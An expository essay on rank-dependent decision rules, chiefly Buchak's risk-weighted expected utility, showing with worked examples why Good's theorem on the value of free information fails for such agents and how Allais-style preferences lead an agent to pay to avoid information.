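# The value of free information and new abilities under risk-weighted decision rules

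## Weighting outcomes by their rank

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends on facts she does not know. The standard answer is expected utility theory. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much she values it. For each option, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. Such an agent never has reason to turn down free information if she is sure to reason well about it, because looking first is at least as good a prospect as choosing straight away.

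Many people are cautious in ways that expected utility theory has trouble representing, and much of that caution looks reasonable. From about the 1980s economists, and later philosophers, developed rival rules that weight each outcome by its rank from worst to best as well as by its probability. Oddly, an agent who follows one of these rules will sometimes pay to stay ignorant, and will sometimes refuse a free new option or skill. Some philosophers count this against the rules, while others accept it as part of being cautious. Judging between these views takes some arithmetic, starting here with the version that philosophers discuss most, Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU).

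### The formula

Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 1, a 1/4 chance of 2 and a 1/4 chance of 4, where the outcomes are utilities. The textbook calculation gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 = 2. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, reaches the same figure by another route. She begins with the worst outcome, 1, which the agent is certain to get or beat. On top of that the agent has a 1/2 chance of gaining at least 1 more, which adds 1/2, and a 1/4 chance of gaining a further 2, which adds another 1/2. For outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the general recipe is:

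EU = u₁ + (p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + (p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + pₙ(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The sum of probabilities in front of each improvement is the chance of doing at least that well.

So far only the bookkeeping is new. But the new layout brings an assumption into the open: a chance p of some improvement adds exactly p times the size of the improvement. Buchak sees no reason why every rational agent should count chances at that rate. Two people can agree on how good each outcome is and on how likely it is, and still differ over how much a mere chance of something better should count against a guarantee. So she passes each of those probabilities through a function r, the risk function, before it enters the sum:

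REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r is increasing and turns probabilities into weights, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Buchak's sample risk function is r(p) = p², which is also the main example in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019). An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. With r(p) = p², the agent starts from 0 and adds r(1/2) × 10 = 1/4 × 10, so the gamble is worth only 2.5 to her. The gamble with three outcomes has an expected utility of 2, but she values it at 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375.

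When the terms are collected by outcome, the weight on each outcome is r of the chance of doing at least that well, minus r of the chance of doing strictly better. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) describes Buchak's rule this way. In the three-outcome gamble, the weights are 3/4 for the outcome 1, 3/16 for the outcome 2 and 1/16 for the outcome 4, which add up to 1. The outcomes 2 and 4 are equally probable, but 2 has three times the weight because it ranks lower, which is why the rule is called "rank-dependent".

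If r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. If r lies below the probability, improvements count for less and the worst outcome for more, and the agent is risk-avoidant. In the extreme case, r(p) = 0 for every p below 1, and the agent considers only the worst possible outcome. Buchak calls an agent risk-averse only if the risk function is convex, a slightly narrower condition under which an extra bit of probability is worth more the more probable the good outcome already is. With r(p) = p², raising the chance from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19 to the weight, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01. Campbell-Moore and Salow need only the weaker condition that r lies below p, and r(p) = p² meets both conditions.

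The agent who values the coin flip at 2.5 still thinks the coin is fair, so this valuation does not reflect pessimism about the facts.

### The worse of two draws

When r(p) = p², the REU of a gamble is the expected value of the worse of two independent draws from it. This follows from a point that Wakker (1989) makes in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* about all rules of this form: the value of a gamble is the ordinary expected value of a second gamble, obtained by applying the transformation to each probability of getting at least a given amount. Suppose a single draw yields at least x with probability q. Two independent draws both yield at least x with probability q², so this is also the probability that the worse of them yields at least x. The second gamble is therefore the worse of two independent draws from the first.

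The coin flip example confirms this, since two flips both come up 10 with probability 1/4 and the worse result is otherwise 0, so the worse result averages 2.5. In the three-outcome gamble, the worse of two draws is 4 with probability 1/16, 2 with probability 3/16 and 1 with probability 3/4, which are the weights found above.

The shortcut also puts a figure on the agent's dislike of spread. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. It follows that

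REU = EU − ½ × (expected gap between two independent draws)

when r(p) = p². Two draws from the coin flip differ by 10 half the time, so the expected gap is 5, and 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A gamble with no spread loses nothing.

The agent plays only once, and the second draw is just a way to calculate the gamble's value. Other exponents work the same way, so r(p) = p³ corresponds to the worst of three draws. A risk-seeking agent who goes by the better of two draws has r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)². Most risk functions have no such simple interpretation.

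### Caution about money and caution about chances

Buchak's case for a separate risk function begins with two people who make the same choice. Alice and Bob would each rather have $50 than a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. An expected-utility theorist must explain both preferences with a utility function on which each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. That describes Alice well but seems to get Bob's reason wrong.

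Even if only choices matter and not the reasons for them, expected-utility theory has a problem, because getting these choices right makes it get others wrong. Buchak cites a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. If an expected-utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone would do that. Suppose instead that Bob's utility equals his dollars and r(p) = p². He turns down the small bet, since −100 + 1/4 × 210 = −47.5, but takes the large one once the possible gain passes $3,000. His caution grows only in proportion to the stakes.

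Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that Bob doesn't call for a new rule, because the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One well-known way to defend orthodoxy is to describe outcomes more finely, so that getting nothing after passing up a sure gain counts as worse than simply getting nothing. The standard worry, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), is that the constraints of decision theory become trivial if theorists may redescribe outcomes freely. Buchak's defenders can cite a theorem that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, those preferences determine her probabilities and her risk function uniquely, and her utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Given enough cases, Alice and Bob would then choose differently, and nobody would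 have to rely on what they say about their motives.

When a gamble's outcomes are given in utilities, like the 10 and the 0 above, those numbers already reflect Alice's kind of caution, so any remaining caution comes from r.

### Why the function applies to "at least this much"

Wakker explains why a seemingly simpler rule fails. This rule transforms the probability of each outcome separately, multiplying each utility by some function φ of its own probability and adding the results. Psychologists tried this in the 1950s, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the idea central to their original prospect theory of 1979.

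Suppose φ(p) = p² and a gamble offers an even chance of 10 or 9.9. Each outcome gets weight 1/4, so the gamble is worth 1/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 9.9 = 4.975. If the better outcome is lowered from 10 to 9.9, the only outcome left has probability 1 and the value rises to 9.9, so making the gamble worse nearly doubles its value. An agent who followed this rule would even prefer a sure 5 to the original gamble, which always yields at least 9.9. The sure 5 is a dominated option, meaning it is worse however things turn out, and caution cannot justify choosing it. A concave φ produces the opposite mistake. With φ(p) = √p, the original gamble is worth about 14, and the agent prefers it to a sure 10.

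The fault arises because the weight for a combined probability can differ from the sum of the weights for its parts. When it does, an agent's valuation jumps at the moment two outcomes coincide. Among the increasing functions with φ(1) = 1, only φ(p) = p avoids this. Quiggin's remedy, which Wakker defends, transforms the probability of an outcome *or anything better*, so outcomes can merge without a jump. Under REU the gamble between 10 and 9.9 is worth 9.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 9.925, a little above a sure 9.9, as it should be. Buchak notes more generally that, so long as r increases, raising the chance of a better outcome always makes a gamble better.

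Wakker shows that one can equally well transform the probability of an outcome or anything worse, instead of the probability of an outcome or anything better, provided one replaces r(p) with 1 − r(1 − p).

One drawback is that an outcome's weight changes abruptly when its rank changes. For example, suppose a gamble gives an even chance of 10 or x, and r(p) = p². While x is below 10, each unit added to x raises the value of the gamble by 3/4 of a unit. Once x passes 10, it is the better outcome, and each further unit adds only 1/4, even though the probability of x is still one half. Wakker thinks this sudden change is among the most serious intuitive difficulties for the approach.

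### Relatives of the rule

The form predates Buchak's work. Buchak (2017) lists its relatives, beginning with the anticipated utility theory that the economist John Quiggin published in 1982. Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 leaves sums of money as they are and represents an agent's whole attitude to risk by transforming the probabilities. Choquet expected utility, which David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed in the same decade, attaches weights directly to events, so it suits an agent who has no precise probabilities, for instance about the colour of a ball from an urn of unknown contents. Cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 revision of prospect theory, applies ranks separately to gains and to losses. Tversky and Kahneman wanted to describe how people actually choose, whereas Buchak asks how they may rationally choose.

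Buchak's own contribution to the formalism is to separate how likely the agent thinks an event is from how much the agent lets it count. In REU, the agent's own probabilities express the first and r expresses the second. A Choquet weight combines the two, and Quiggin takes the probabilities as given from outside. The separation matters for questions about information because learning changes probabilities and, on the usual assumption, leaves r unchanged.

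Banks and insurers often use a rule from the same family when they measure risk by expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst 5 per cent. An agent who valued gambles by the average of their worst half would have r(p) = 0 up to p = 1/2 and r(p) = 2p − 1 from there on. She would value an even chance of 10 or 0 at 0. Because this r is flat up to p = 1/2, she would also be indifferent to any improvement confined to the better half of a gamble, and so would respect dominance only in the weak sense that she never prefers the worse gamble.

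### The sure-thing principle

Except in special cases such as r(p) = p, these rules violate a principle that the statistician Leonard Savage made an axiom of expected utility theory in 1954. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, retells the story Savage used to introduce it. A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property. He would buy it if he knew that the Democrat was going to win the next election, and he would also buy it if he knew that the Republican was. Savage concludes that he should buy it even without knowing who will win.

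Suppose two options have the same outcome whenever some event E fails to occur. Under the sure-thing principle, an agent's preference between them should depend only on what they yield if E occurs, so replacing the shared outcome with a different shared outcome should make no difference. The matching condition for known probabilities is called independence. If an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, she should also prefer a mixture of A and a third lottery C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions.

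Expected utility satisfies the principle because an option's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of its expected utility if E occurs and its expected utility if E does not. A shared outcome adds the same amount to both options' expected utilities, so it cancels when they are compared.

Under REU it need not cancel. Toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, both options give the same outcome, c. If it lands heads, the safe option gives 3, and the risky option gives a further even chance of 10 or 0. With r(p) = p² the values are:

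| Shared outcome on tails | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| c = 10 | 4.75 | 5.625 |

The agent prefers the safe option when tails brings 0 and the risky one when tails brings 10, although both options give the same outcome on tails. The shape of r explains the switch. When c = 0, the risky option's quarter chance of 10 raises the total chance of 10 from 0 to 1/4, and r rises by 1/16. When c = 10, it raises the total from 1/2 to 3/4, and r rises by 5/16, so the quarter chance is worth five times as much. The value of the safe option's 3 only triples.

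The agent's preferences in the second row of the table also conflict with the reasoning of Savage's businessman. If she knew that the coin had landed heads, she would value the safe option at 3 and the risky one at 2.5. If she knew that it had landed tails, she would be indifferent between them. Yet she prefers the risky option when she doesn't know how the coin landed.

Rank-dependent rules keep a restricted form of the principle. Wakker's version covers pairs of gambles that rank the states of the world in the same order from best to worst. If two such gambles share an outcome, changing it in both cannot reverse the preference between them, provided the change preserves that order. Pettigrew counts Quiggin's and Buchak's theories among those designed to allow a famous pattern of choices, due to the economist Maurice Allais, that violates the full principle.

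Campbell-Moore and Salow apply REU to cases where information arrives before a choice. Like Buchak, they assume that the agent is sophisticated, meaning that she predicts what she will prefer after learning something and decides now based on that prediction, whereas a resolute agent would stick to her original plan. They also assume that their agent updates by conditional probability, so when she learns E, her new probability for any claim is her old probability that the claim and E are both true, divided by her old probability for E.

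## Why free information never hurts an expected-utility maximiser

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a puzzle about a racehorse called Eclipse. Someone who knows only that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse gives the horse one probability of winning, and someone who also knows many other facts about the race gives it a different one. On the view of probability Ayer was attacking, each probability correctly measures how strongly the evidence behind it supports the claim that Eclipse will win, so neither is more correct than the other. Yet anyone would rather bet using the second, and Ayer asked what makes it better.

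The statistician I. J. Good gave a practical answer in a three-page note in 1967. He argued that an agent who maximises expected utility can expect to do at least as well by looking at free evidence before she chooses as by choosing without it. Good remarked that seventeen distinguished philosophers of science, including Ayer, had overlooked the connection to expected utility.

Before Good, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proved a version of this result in the 1920s but never published it, and Savage proved one in his 1954 book. Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, was the first to publish one, in the journal *Mind* in 1931. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs her argument with a bag of coins. Red coins land heads 80 per cent of the time and blue coins 30 per cent. A coin drawn at random from the bag is as likely to land heads as tails,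 so two coins in five are red. Suppose a bettor wins 10 for calling a flip correctly. If she can't see the coin's colour, either call is worth 5. If she can, she calls heads on red, worth 8, and tails on blue, worth 7, so her average rises to 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.4.

Hosiasson's reasoning is general. An informed bettor can still make the bet an uninformed one would make, and chooses differently only when another bet has a higher expected value. Her proof covers repeated bets and relies in part on assumptions about how often each kind of case occurs. Good's proof covers any decision, including one the agent faces only once.

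### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose an agent is about to choose from a fixed set of options and can first learn the answer to some question. According to Good's theorem, the expected utility of learning and then choosing is at least as high as that of choosing now. It is strictly higher if there is some chance of an answer after which the option she would have chosen is no longer among the best. The theorem belongs to Savage's version of expected utility theory (in Richard Jeffrey's version it can fail) and depends on these conditions:

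- The possible answers are true and mutually exclusive, and one of them holds in every case.
- The agent updates by conditional probability and then picks the option with the highest expected utility, and she is certain beforehand that she will do both.
- Learning the answer costs nothing and does not change how good any option's outcome would be.
- Neither looking nor choosing affects the state of the world that she is uncertain about.

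The assumption that information is free is the easiest of these to relax, since one can subtract any cost from the benefit. The agent also doesn't need to know in advance which decision she will face. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds as long as she also updates on the fact that she faces this decision and no other.

The first condition matters more than it may seem to, as one of Pettigrew's examples shows. A handkerchief in someone's pocket is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If asked about the colour, its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Either answer would be true, but the two overlap. An agent can ask him before deciding whether to take a gamble that gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before asking, she gives the gamble an expected utility of −1/3, so she would decline it. After either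 answer, she would give teal a probability of 1/2, value the gamble at 1/2 and accept. She can foresee that asking will lead her to accept whatever the colour is, so she expects to do better by not asking. Her mistake is to update only on the content of the answer. If she also considered when the owner would say "teal or ochre", she would realise that this answer means the handkerchief is ochre, and asking would be worth 1/3.

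In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms illustrates the other conditions. A prisoner who expects her captor to put a worm in her brain that will make her believe the opposite of whatever she observes has good reason not to observe anything. So does a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adds a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who does better not to learn who the villain is before choosing. Learning this would spoil the novel, so the information isn't free in the sense the theorem requires.

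### The proof

In Pettigrew's main example, an agent is deciding whether to go out and thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in the sun, 6 in the wind and 1 in the rain, which averages 7, so without more information she stays in. Now suppose she can first learn whether it is raining, and nothing else.

| | No rain (probability 2/3) | Rain (probability 1/3) | Average |
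|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go out | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Better of the two | 10 | 8 | 9.33 |

If she chooses now, the best average she can get is 8, the higher of the first two averages. If she looks first, she gets the better entry in each column, so her average is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8 ≈ 9.33.

The proof has three steps. First, the expected utility of an option is the average of its expected utilities given each possible answer, weighted by the probabilities of the answers. For going out, 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 gives back the original 7. Second, the best entry in a column is at least as high as the entry for any particular option, including the option that is best on average. Third, if each number in one list is at least as high as its partner in another, then so is the average. For options A₁, A₂, … and possible answers E₁, E₂, …, this gives:

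Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ given Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(Aⱼ given Eₖ)

The left side is the value of looking at the information before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. The two differ only in whether the agent picks the best option before or after averaging.

The two sides are equal when one option is best in every column. For example, learning only whether it is windy is worth nothing to this agent. Going out is worth 6 if it is windy and 7.5 on average if it isn't, so she stays in either way. Learning exactly what the weather is would raise her expected utility to 10, so a full report is worth 2 to her. Learning only whether it is raining is worth 1.33.

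### True information can mislead

The theorem needs a proof, even if it looks obvious, because true information can lead an agent to a choice that turns out worse. Suppose that it is windy and the agent learns that it isn't raining. She goes out and gets 6, when without looking she would have stayed in and got 8. Campbell-Moore and Salow, following Buchak, call evidence of this kind instrumentally misleading, because it makes an action rational that turns out worse than the one the agent would otherwise have taken.

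The theorem guarantees only that looking is a better prospect, so looking can still lead to a worse result. In this case, it leaves the agent 2 worse off if it is windy and 6 better off if it is sunny, and makes no difference if it rains. Each kind of weather has a probability of 1/3, so the expected gain is 1.33, the difference between 8 and 9.33.

The gains outweigh the losses because the agent changes her mind only when the new option has a higher expected utility given what she has learned. If going out in the sun were worth 9 instead of 14, going out on a day without rain would be worth only 7.5 on average. She would stay in, so the wind could not make her worse off.

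### Ramsey's picture

Ramsey illustrated the theorem with a diagram. In the weather case, let p be the probability of rain, with the remaining probability split equally between sun and wind. Going out has expected utility 10 − 9p, a downward-sloping line, and staying in has expected utility 8, a flat line. An agent who picks the better option gets the higher of the two values, so her expected utility falls from 10 to 8 as p rises from 0 to 2/9 and stays at 8 after that.

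Her p is now 1/3 and her expected utility is 8. If she looks, p will become either 0, where her best option is worth 10, or 1, where it is worth 8. The straight line joining those two points has a height of 9.33 at p = 1/3, and the value of looking is the difference between 9.33 and 8, which is 1.33. For any number of options, the graph of the best expected utility against p is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, one for each option. This edge is convex, so a straight line joining two of its points is never below it.

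The argument from the diagram doesn't require the agent to become certain of anything. A glimpse of the sky in poor light may shift her probability of rain without teaching her any statement she could write down. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds if she trusts her future probabilities, meaning that her present probability for a claim, supposing she will end up giving it probability x, is also x. Her possible future probabilities then average out to her present one, so the same argument works.

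### More and less informative experiments

Good's theorem compares some information with none. Pettigrew notes that Hosiasson had already compared more information with less. For example, if the costs are the same, learning the temperatures in both Baltimore and Boston is never a worse prospect than learning only Baltimore's. The statistician David Blackwell extended the comparison to information that may be wrong.

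An experiment, in Blackwell's sense, is any source of information with a known probability of each result in each state of the world. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951) adopts from earlier work the idea that one experiment is more informative than another if an agent who uses it can do at least as well in every decision problem. Nobody can check every decision problem, but Blackwell's theorem gives an equivalent condition on the experiments themselves. As *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz 2026) states it, one experiment is at least as informative as another exactly when someone could produce the second experiment's results by adding noise to the first's, where the noise is independent of the state of the world.

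Suppose, in the weather case, that a forecaster knows whether it will rain but randomly gives the opposite report one time in five. She reports no rain with probability 0.6, and the chance of rain is then 1/9, so going out is worth 9. She reports rain with probability 0.4, and the agent then stays in, which is worth 8. Listening to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.6, compared with 9.33 for an accurate report and 8 for no report. If she were right less than about 64 per cent of the time, the agent would stay in even after a report of no rain, and the forecast would be worthless for this decision.

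Added noise never helps an expected-utility maximiser, because an agent with the accurate report could scramble it herself and match whatever an agent with the scrambled report achieves. It is harder to prove the converse, that whenever one experiment is more informative than another, adding noise to the first can produce the second. Blackwell proved this only for two possible states of the world in 1951, and more generally in a second paper in 1953.

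Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked. Learning whether it is raining is worth more to the agent above than learning whether it is windy, but not to someone who wants to fly a kite, and adding noise to one answer would not produce the other. Tamuz gives a less obvious case. A yes-or-no signal that is sometimes wrong never outranks a measurement with a bell-shaped error, however large that error is. Even a very imprecise measurement occasionally gives an extreme reading that is almost conclusive, which matters when the agent should act only if she is nearly certain.

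### The step that fails under REU

The first step of Good's proof fails for REU because an option's REU is not always the average of its REUs given each possible answer. With r(p) = p², an agent values going out at 1 + 4/9 × 5 + 1/9 × 8 = 4.11. She would value it at 6 + 1/4 × 8 = 8 if she knew it wasn't raining, and at 1 if she knew it was. The average of those values is 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 1 = 5.67, well above 4.11.

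The difference arises because an outcome's weight depends on its rank. In the gamble as a whole, getting rained on is the worst outcome and has a weight of 5/9. When the agent averages the two conditional values, rain has a weight of only 1/3, its probability, because once she knows it is raining there are no better outcomes to rank it against.

The other two steps are arithmetic and still hold. The average of the best conditional REUs is never lower than the average for any one option. But a sophisticated REU agent doesn't use either average to decide whether to look. She values choosing now by the REU of the option she would pick, and looking by the REU of the overall outcome profile from looking and then choosing. The proof doesn't show that looking is worth at least as much to her as choosing now, and the argument that noise never helps fails for the same reason.

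Pettigrew also derives Good's theorem from the sure-thing principle. Whatever an expected-utility maximiser learns, she will think the option she then picks is at least as good as the one she would have picked without looking. By the sure-thing principle, she should therefore be willing to look. An REU agent will also think her later choice is at least as good, whatever she learns. But because her preferences violate the principle, she can know this in advance and still prefer not to look.

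## How a risk-weighted agent comes to refuse free information

In 1953 Maurice Allais published the pair of choices that became the standard challenge to the sure-thing principle. Campbell-Moore and Salow give a version with smaller prizes. An agent holds one of 100 lottery tickets but doesn't know its number. She chooses between L1 and L2 or, in a separate problem, between L3 and L4.

| Ticket number | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
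|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2–11 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 12–100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 but L4 to L3. L1 guarantees 1,000, whereas L3 guarantees nothing and is only slightly more likely to pay out than L4 (11 per cent against 10). No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences, however she values money. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same on both options, so they can't affect which option has the higher expected utility. On the other eleven tickets, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 to L4.

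An agent whose utility equals money and whose risk function is r(p) = p² values L1 at 1,000. To value L2, she starts from 0, adds 0.99² × 1,000 = 980.1 for the 99 per cent chance of at least 1,000, and adds 0.1² × 1,000 = 10 for the 10 per cent chance of 1,000 more. The total is 990.1, so she prefers L1.

Suppose someone offers to tell her, before she chooses, whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets 1,000 whichever lottery she chooses. If it is, L1 still pays 1,000, but L2 now gives her a 10/11 chance of 2,000, which she values at (10/11)² × 2,000 ≈ 1,653, so she would choose L2. Accepting the offer would therefore give her 0 on ticket 1, 2,000 on tickets 2–11 and 1,000 on the rest. These are the same outcomes as L2, which she values at 990.1 before learning anything. If she declines, she can choose L1, which she values at 1,000, so she declines. She would pay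 up to 9.9 not to be told, since a fee taken off every outcome lowers REU by exactly the fee.

An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities values L2 at 1,090 and takes it straight away. If she learned that her ticket was among the first eleven, she would value L2 at about 1,818 and still take it. She has no reason to pay for the information or to avoid it.

### Why she changes her mind

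L2 pays 1,000 less than L1 on ticket 1, 1,000 more on tickets 2–11, and the same on all other tickets. The agent's choice between them therefore depends on how much weight it gives the possible loss relative to the possible gain.

| | Weight on the loss (ticket 1) | Weight on the gain (tickets 2–11) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, before learning | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Expected utility, after learning "1–11" | 0.09 | 0.91 |
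| REU, before learning | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| REU, after learning "1–11" | 0.17 | 0.83 |

For the expected-utility maximiser, the gain counts ten times as much as the loss both before and after she learns anything. For the REU agent, it counts half as much before and nearly five times as much afterwards. The change comes from the 89 tickets that pay 1,000 on both options. Until she can rule them out, they rank between the loss and the gain. This puts the loss at the bottom of the ranking, where r(p) = p² is steepest, and the gain at the top, where it is almost flat. Once she can rule them out, 2,000 becomes the probable outcome of the riskier option instead of an unlikely improvement on 1,000.

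The risk-weighted agent refuses the information only when L2's top prize, paid on tickets 2–11, is between 1,210 and 2,990. Below 1,210, she would stay with L1 even after learning that her ticket was one of the first eleven. Above 2,990, she would take L2 from the start. She would pay the most to avoid learning, nearly 18, when the prize is just over 1,210. The expected-utility maximiser prefers L2 whenever the prize exceeds 1,100, both before and after learning.

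Allais's own prizes were 1 million and 5 million. With those prizes, an agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money would take the gamble, since she values it at 1.02 million. To reproduce his pattern, she would need either a more cautious risk function or a utility function on which the fifth million adds less utility than the first.

### The other pair of lotteries

With r(p) = p², L3 is worth 0.11² × 1,000 = 12.1 and L4 is worth 0.1² × 2,000 = 20, so the agent takes L4. If she learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven, she again compares a sure 1,000 with a 10/11 chance of 2,000, and she still takes L4. If she learns that it is one of the others, she gets nothing whichever she chooses. The information therefore does her no harm in this pair.

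Campbell-Moore and Salow point out that anyone with Allais's preferences must refuse free information in one of the two problems. An agent who learns that her ticket is among the first eleven faces the same choice in both problems, so she must choose the same way in both. But she started out preferring the safer option in one problem and the riskier option in the other, so the news must reverse one of these preferences.

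Which one it reverses depends on the risk function. Consider an agent who values a gamble at the average of its worst outcome and its expected utility, which is REU with r(p) = p/2 for every p below 1. She values L1 at 1,000 and L2 at 545, and L3 at 55 and L4 at 100, so she has Allais's preferences too. But if she learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven, she prefers the sure 1,000, because the 10/11 chance of 2,000 is worth only 909 to her. She therefore takes L1 in the first pair with or without the information. In the second pair she would switch from L4 to L3, because the news would turn an 11 per cent chance of 1,000 into a certainty, which she values highly. She would pay up to 45 to avoid being told.

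An agent can refuse free information even when no payoff is guaranteed, although both refusals above involve a sure 1,000 at some stage. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives an example with three states, whose probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. One option pays 2, 1 and 0 in these states, and the other pays −1, 4 and 0. With r(p) = p², the first is worth 0.28 and the second 0.14, so the agent takes the first. If she learns that the third state doesn't hold, she values them at 1.11 and 1.22, and takes the second. Both options pay 0 in the third state, so learning whether it holds would give her the second option's payoffs in every state. She values these less than the first option's payoffs beforehand, so she declines the information.

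### Wakker's argument

These cases are instances of a general result. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that any violation of independence leads to a choice in which the agent turns down free information. The argument doesn't use ranks or risk functions, so it applies to every theory that gives up independence.

Suppose there are three lotteries, A, B and C, and an event M with a known probability. An agent prefers B to A, but she also prefers the mixture "A if M happens, C if not" to the mixture "B if M happens, C if not". This violates independence, since replacing A with a lottery she prefers gives her a mixture she likes less. Before she chooses between the mixtures, someone offers to tell her for free whether M has happened.

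1. If she accepts and M hasn't happened, she gets C and has nothing left to choose.
2. If she accepts and M has happened, she knows this and has to choose between A and B. She takes B.
3. Accepting therefore gives her B if M happens and C if not, which is the second mixture.
4. If she declines, she chooses between the mixtures without knowing about M, and takes the first.
5. She prefers the first mixture to the second, so she declines.

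In Allais's first pair, M is the event that the ticket is one of the first eleven. A and C are both a sure 1,000, and B is a 10/11 chance of 2,000.

Together with the fact that expected-utility maximisers never decline free information, this gives Wakker a test for independence, and he counts it in favour of the condition. His argument is related to an older one that the philosopher Edward McClennen had examined and rejected. On the older argument, it should make no difference to an agent whether she chooses before or after chance has settled M. She has the same two strategies in both cases, and since she would choose B afterwards, she should choose the mixture with B beforehand. McClennen, like Allais, saw no reason to accept this. Before M is settled, an agent can care about features of the whole range of outcomes that will not matter to her afterwards. Wakker doesn't need the premise they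 dispute, because he lets the agent care about the whole range and works out what information she will then pay to avoid.

### What the argument assumes

People may not want to know something because they want to avoid responsibility, dread bad news or dislike the effort of taking it in. Wakker excludes such reasons by assuming, much as Good's theorem does, that the information is free and changes nothing except the agent's probabilities. If dread or effort matters in a real case, he thinks a decision theorist should include it in the description of the outcomes and keep the independence axiom unchanged.

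Wakker also assumes that the agent neither likes nor dislikes analysing a decision. Otherwise, she might welcome the information only because it leaves her fewer cases to think about. He concedes that a reader may find his argument circular, because a defender of independence could always explain away an apparent violation by pointing to some hidden drawback. He allows that one could read his paper more as a proposal about what the basic terms of decision theory should cover than as a proof that independence is correct.

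Wakker takes most care over a referee's objection that the argument may presuppose *dynamic consistency*, the condition that an agent approves in advance of the choices she foresees herself making. Citing work on auctions by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, he regards this condition as more or less equivalent to independence. An agent who violates independence has therefore already given up dynamic consistency, so an argument that relied on it would have no force against her.

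Wakker replies that he assumes much less. In step 2 the agent takes B because she prefers it at that moment, and she can foresee this when she decides whether to accept the information. She may well regret it in advance. The holder of the lottery ticket would like to commit now to taking L1 even if her ticket turns out to be one of the first eleven. If she could, learning would leave her with 1,000 on every ticket and do her no harm. But in Wakker's set-up she cannot commit herself, so she can keep L1 only by remaining ignorant. This is sophisticated choice, though he doesn't use the term. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that a theory of resolute choice would make free information acceptable again.

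Wakker's argument also has a small gap. Wakker treats only cases in which both conflicting preferences are strict, and says that the others are analogous. Ye finds that one of them is not quite analogous. If the agent prefers B to A but is indifferent between the two mixtures, the argument shows only that she is indifferent about learning. For example, an agent who considers only the worst outcome prefers a sure 5 to a sure 3, but if a coin toss might leave her with 0 instead, she values both prospects at 0. She violates independence, yet she never strictly prefers to stay ignorant. Whatever she learns, she can still pick the option she would have picked anyway, and she switches only to one whose worst remaining outcome is better.

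This exception arises only if the agent ignores some improvements altogether. If r is continuous and always increasing, making B slightly worse also makes the mixture that contains it slightly worse, which breaks the tie and produces the strict preferences that Wakker's argument requires. So for every such risk function other than r(p) = p, the agent will refuse free information in some situation.

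Wakker remarks that his argument also applies to unknown probabilities if the sure-thing principle replaces independence, and Pettigrew gives an example. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Daniel Ellsberg found that people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "yellow or black" than on "yellow or red". The usual explanation is that they prefer to know the odds. The reasoning that applied to Allais's lotteries implies that, in at least one of these two choices, they want to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow.

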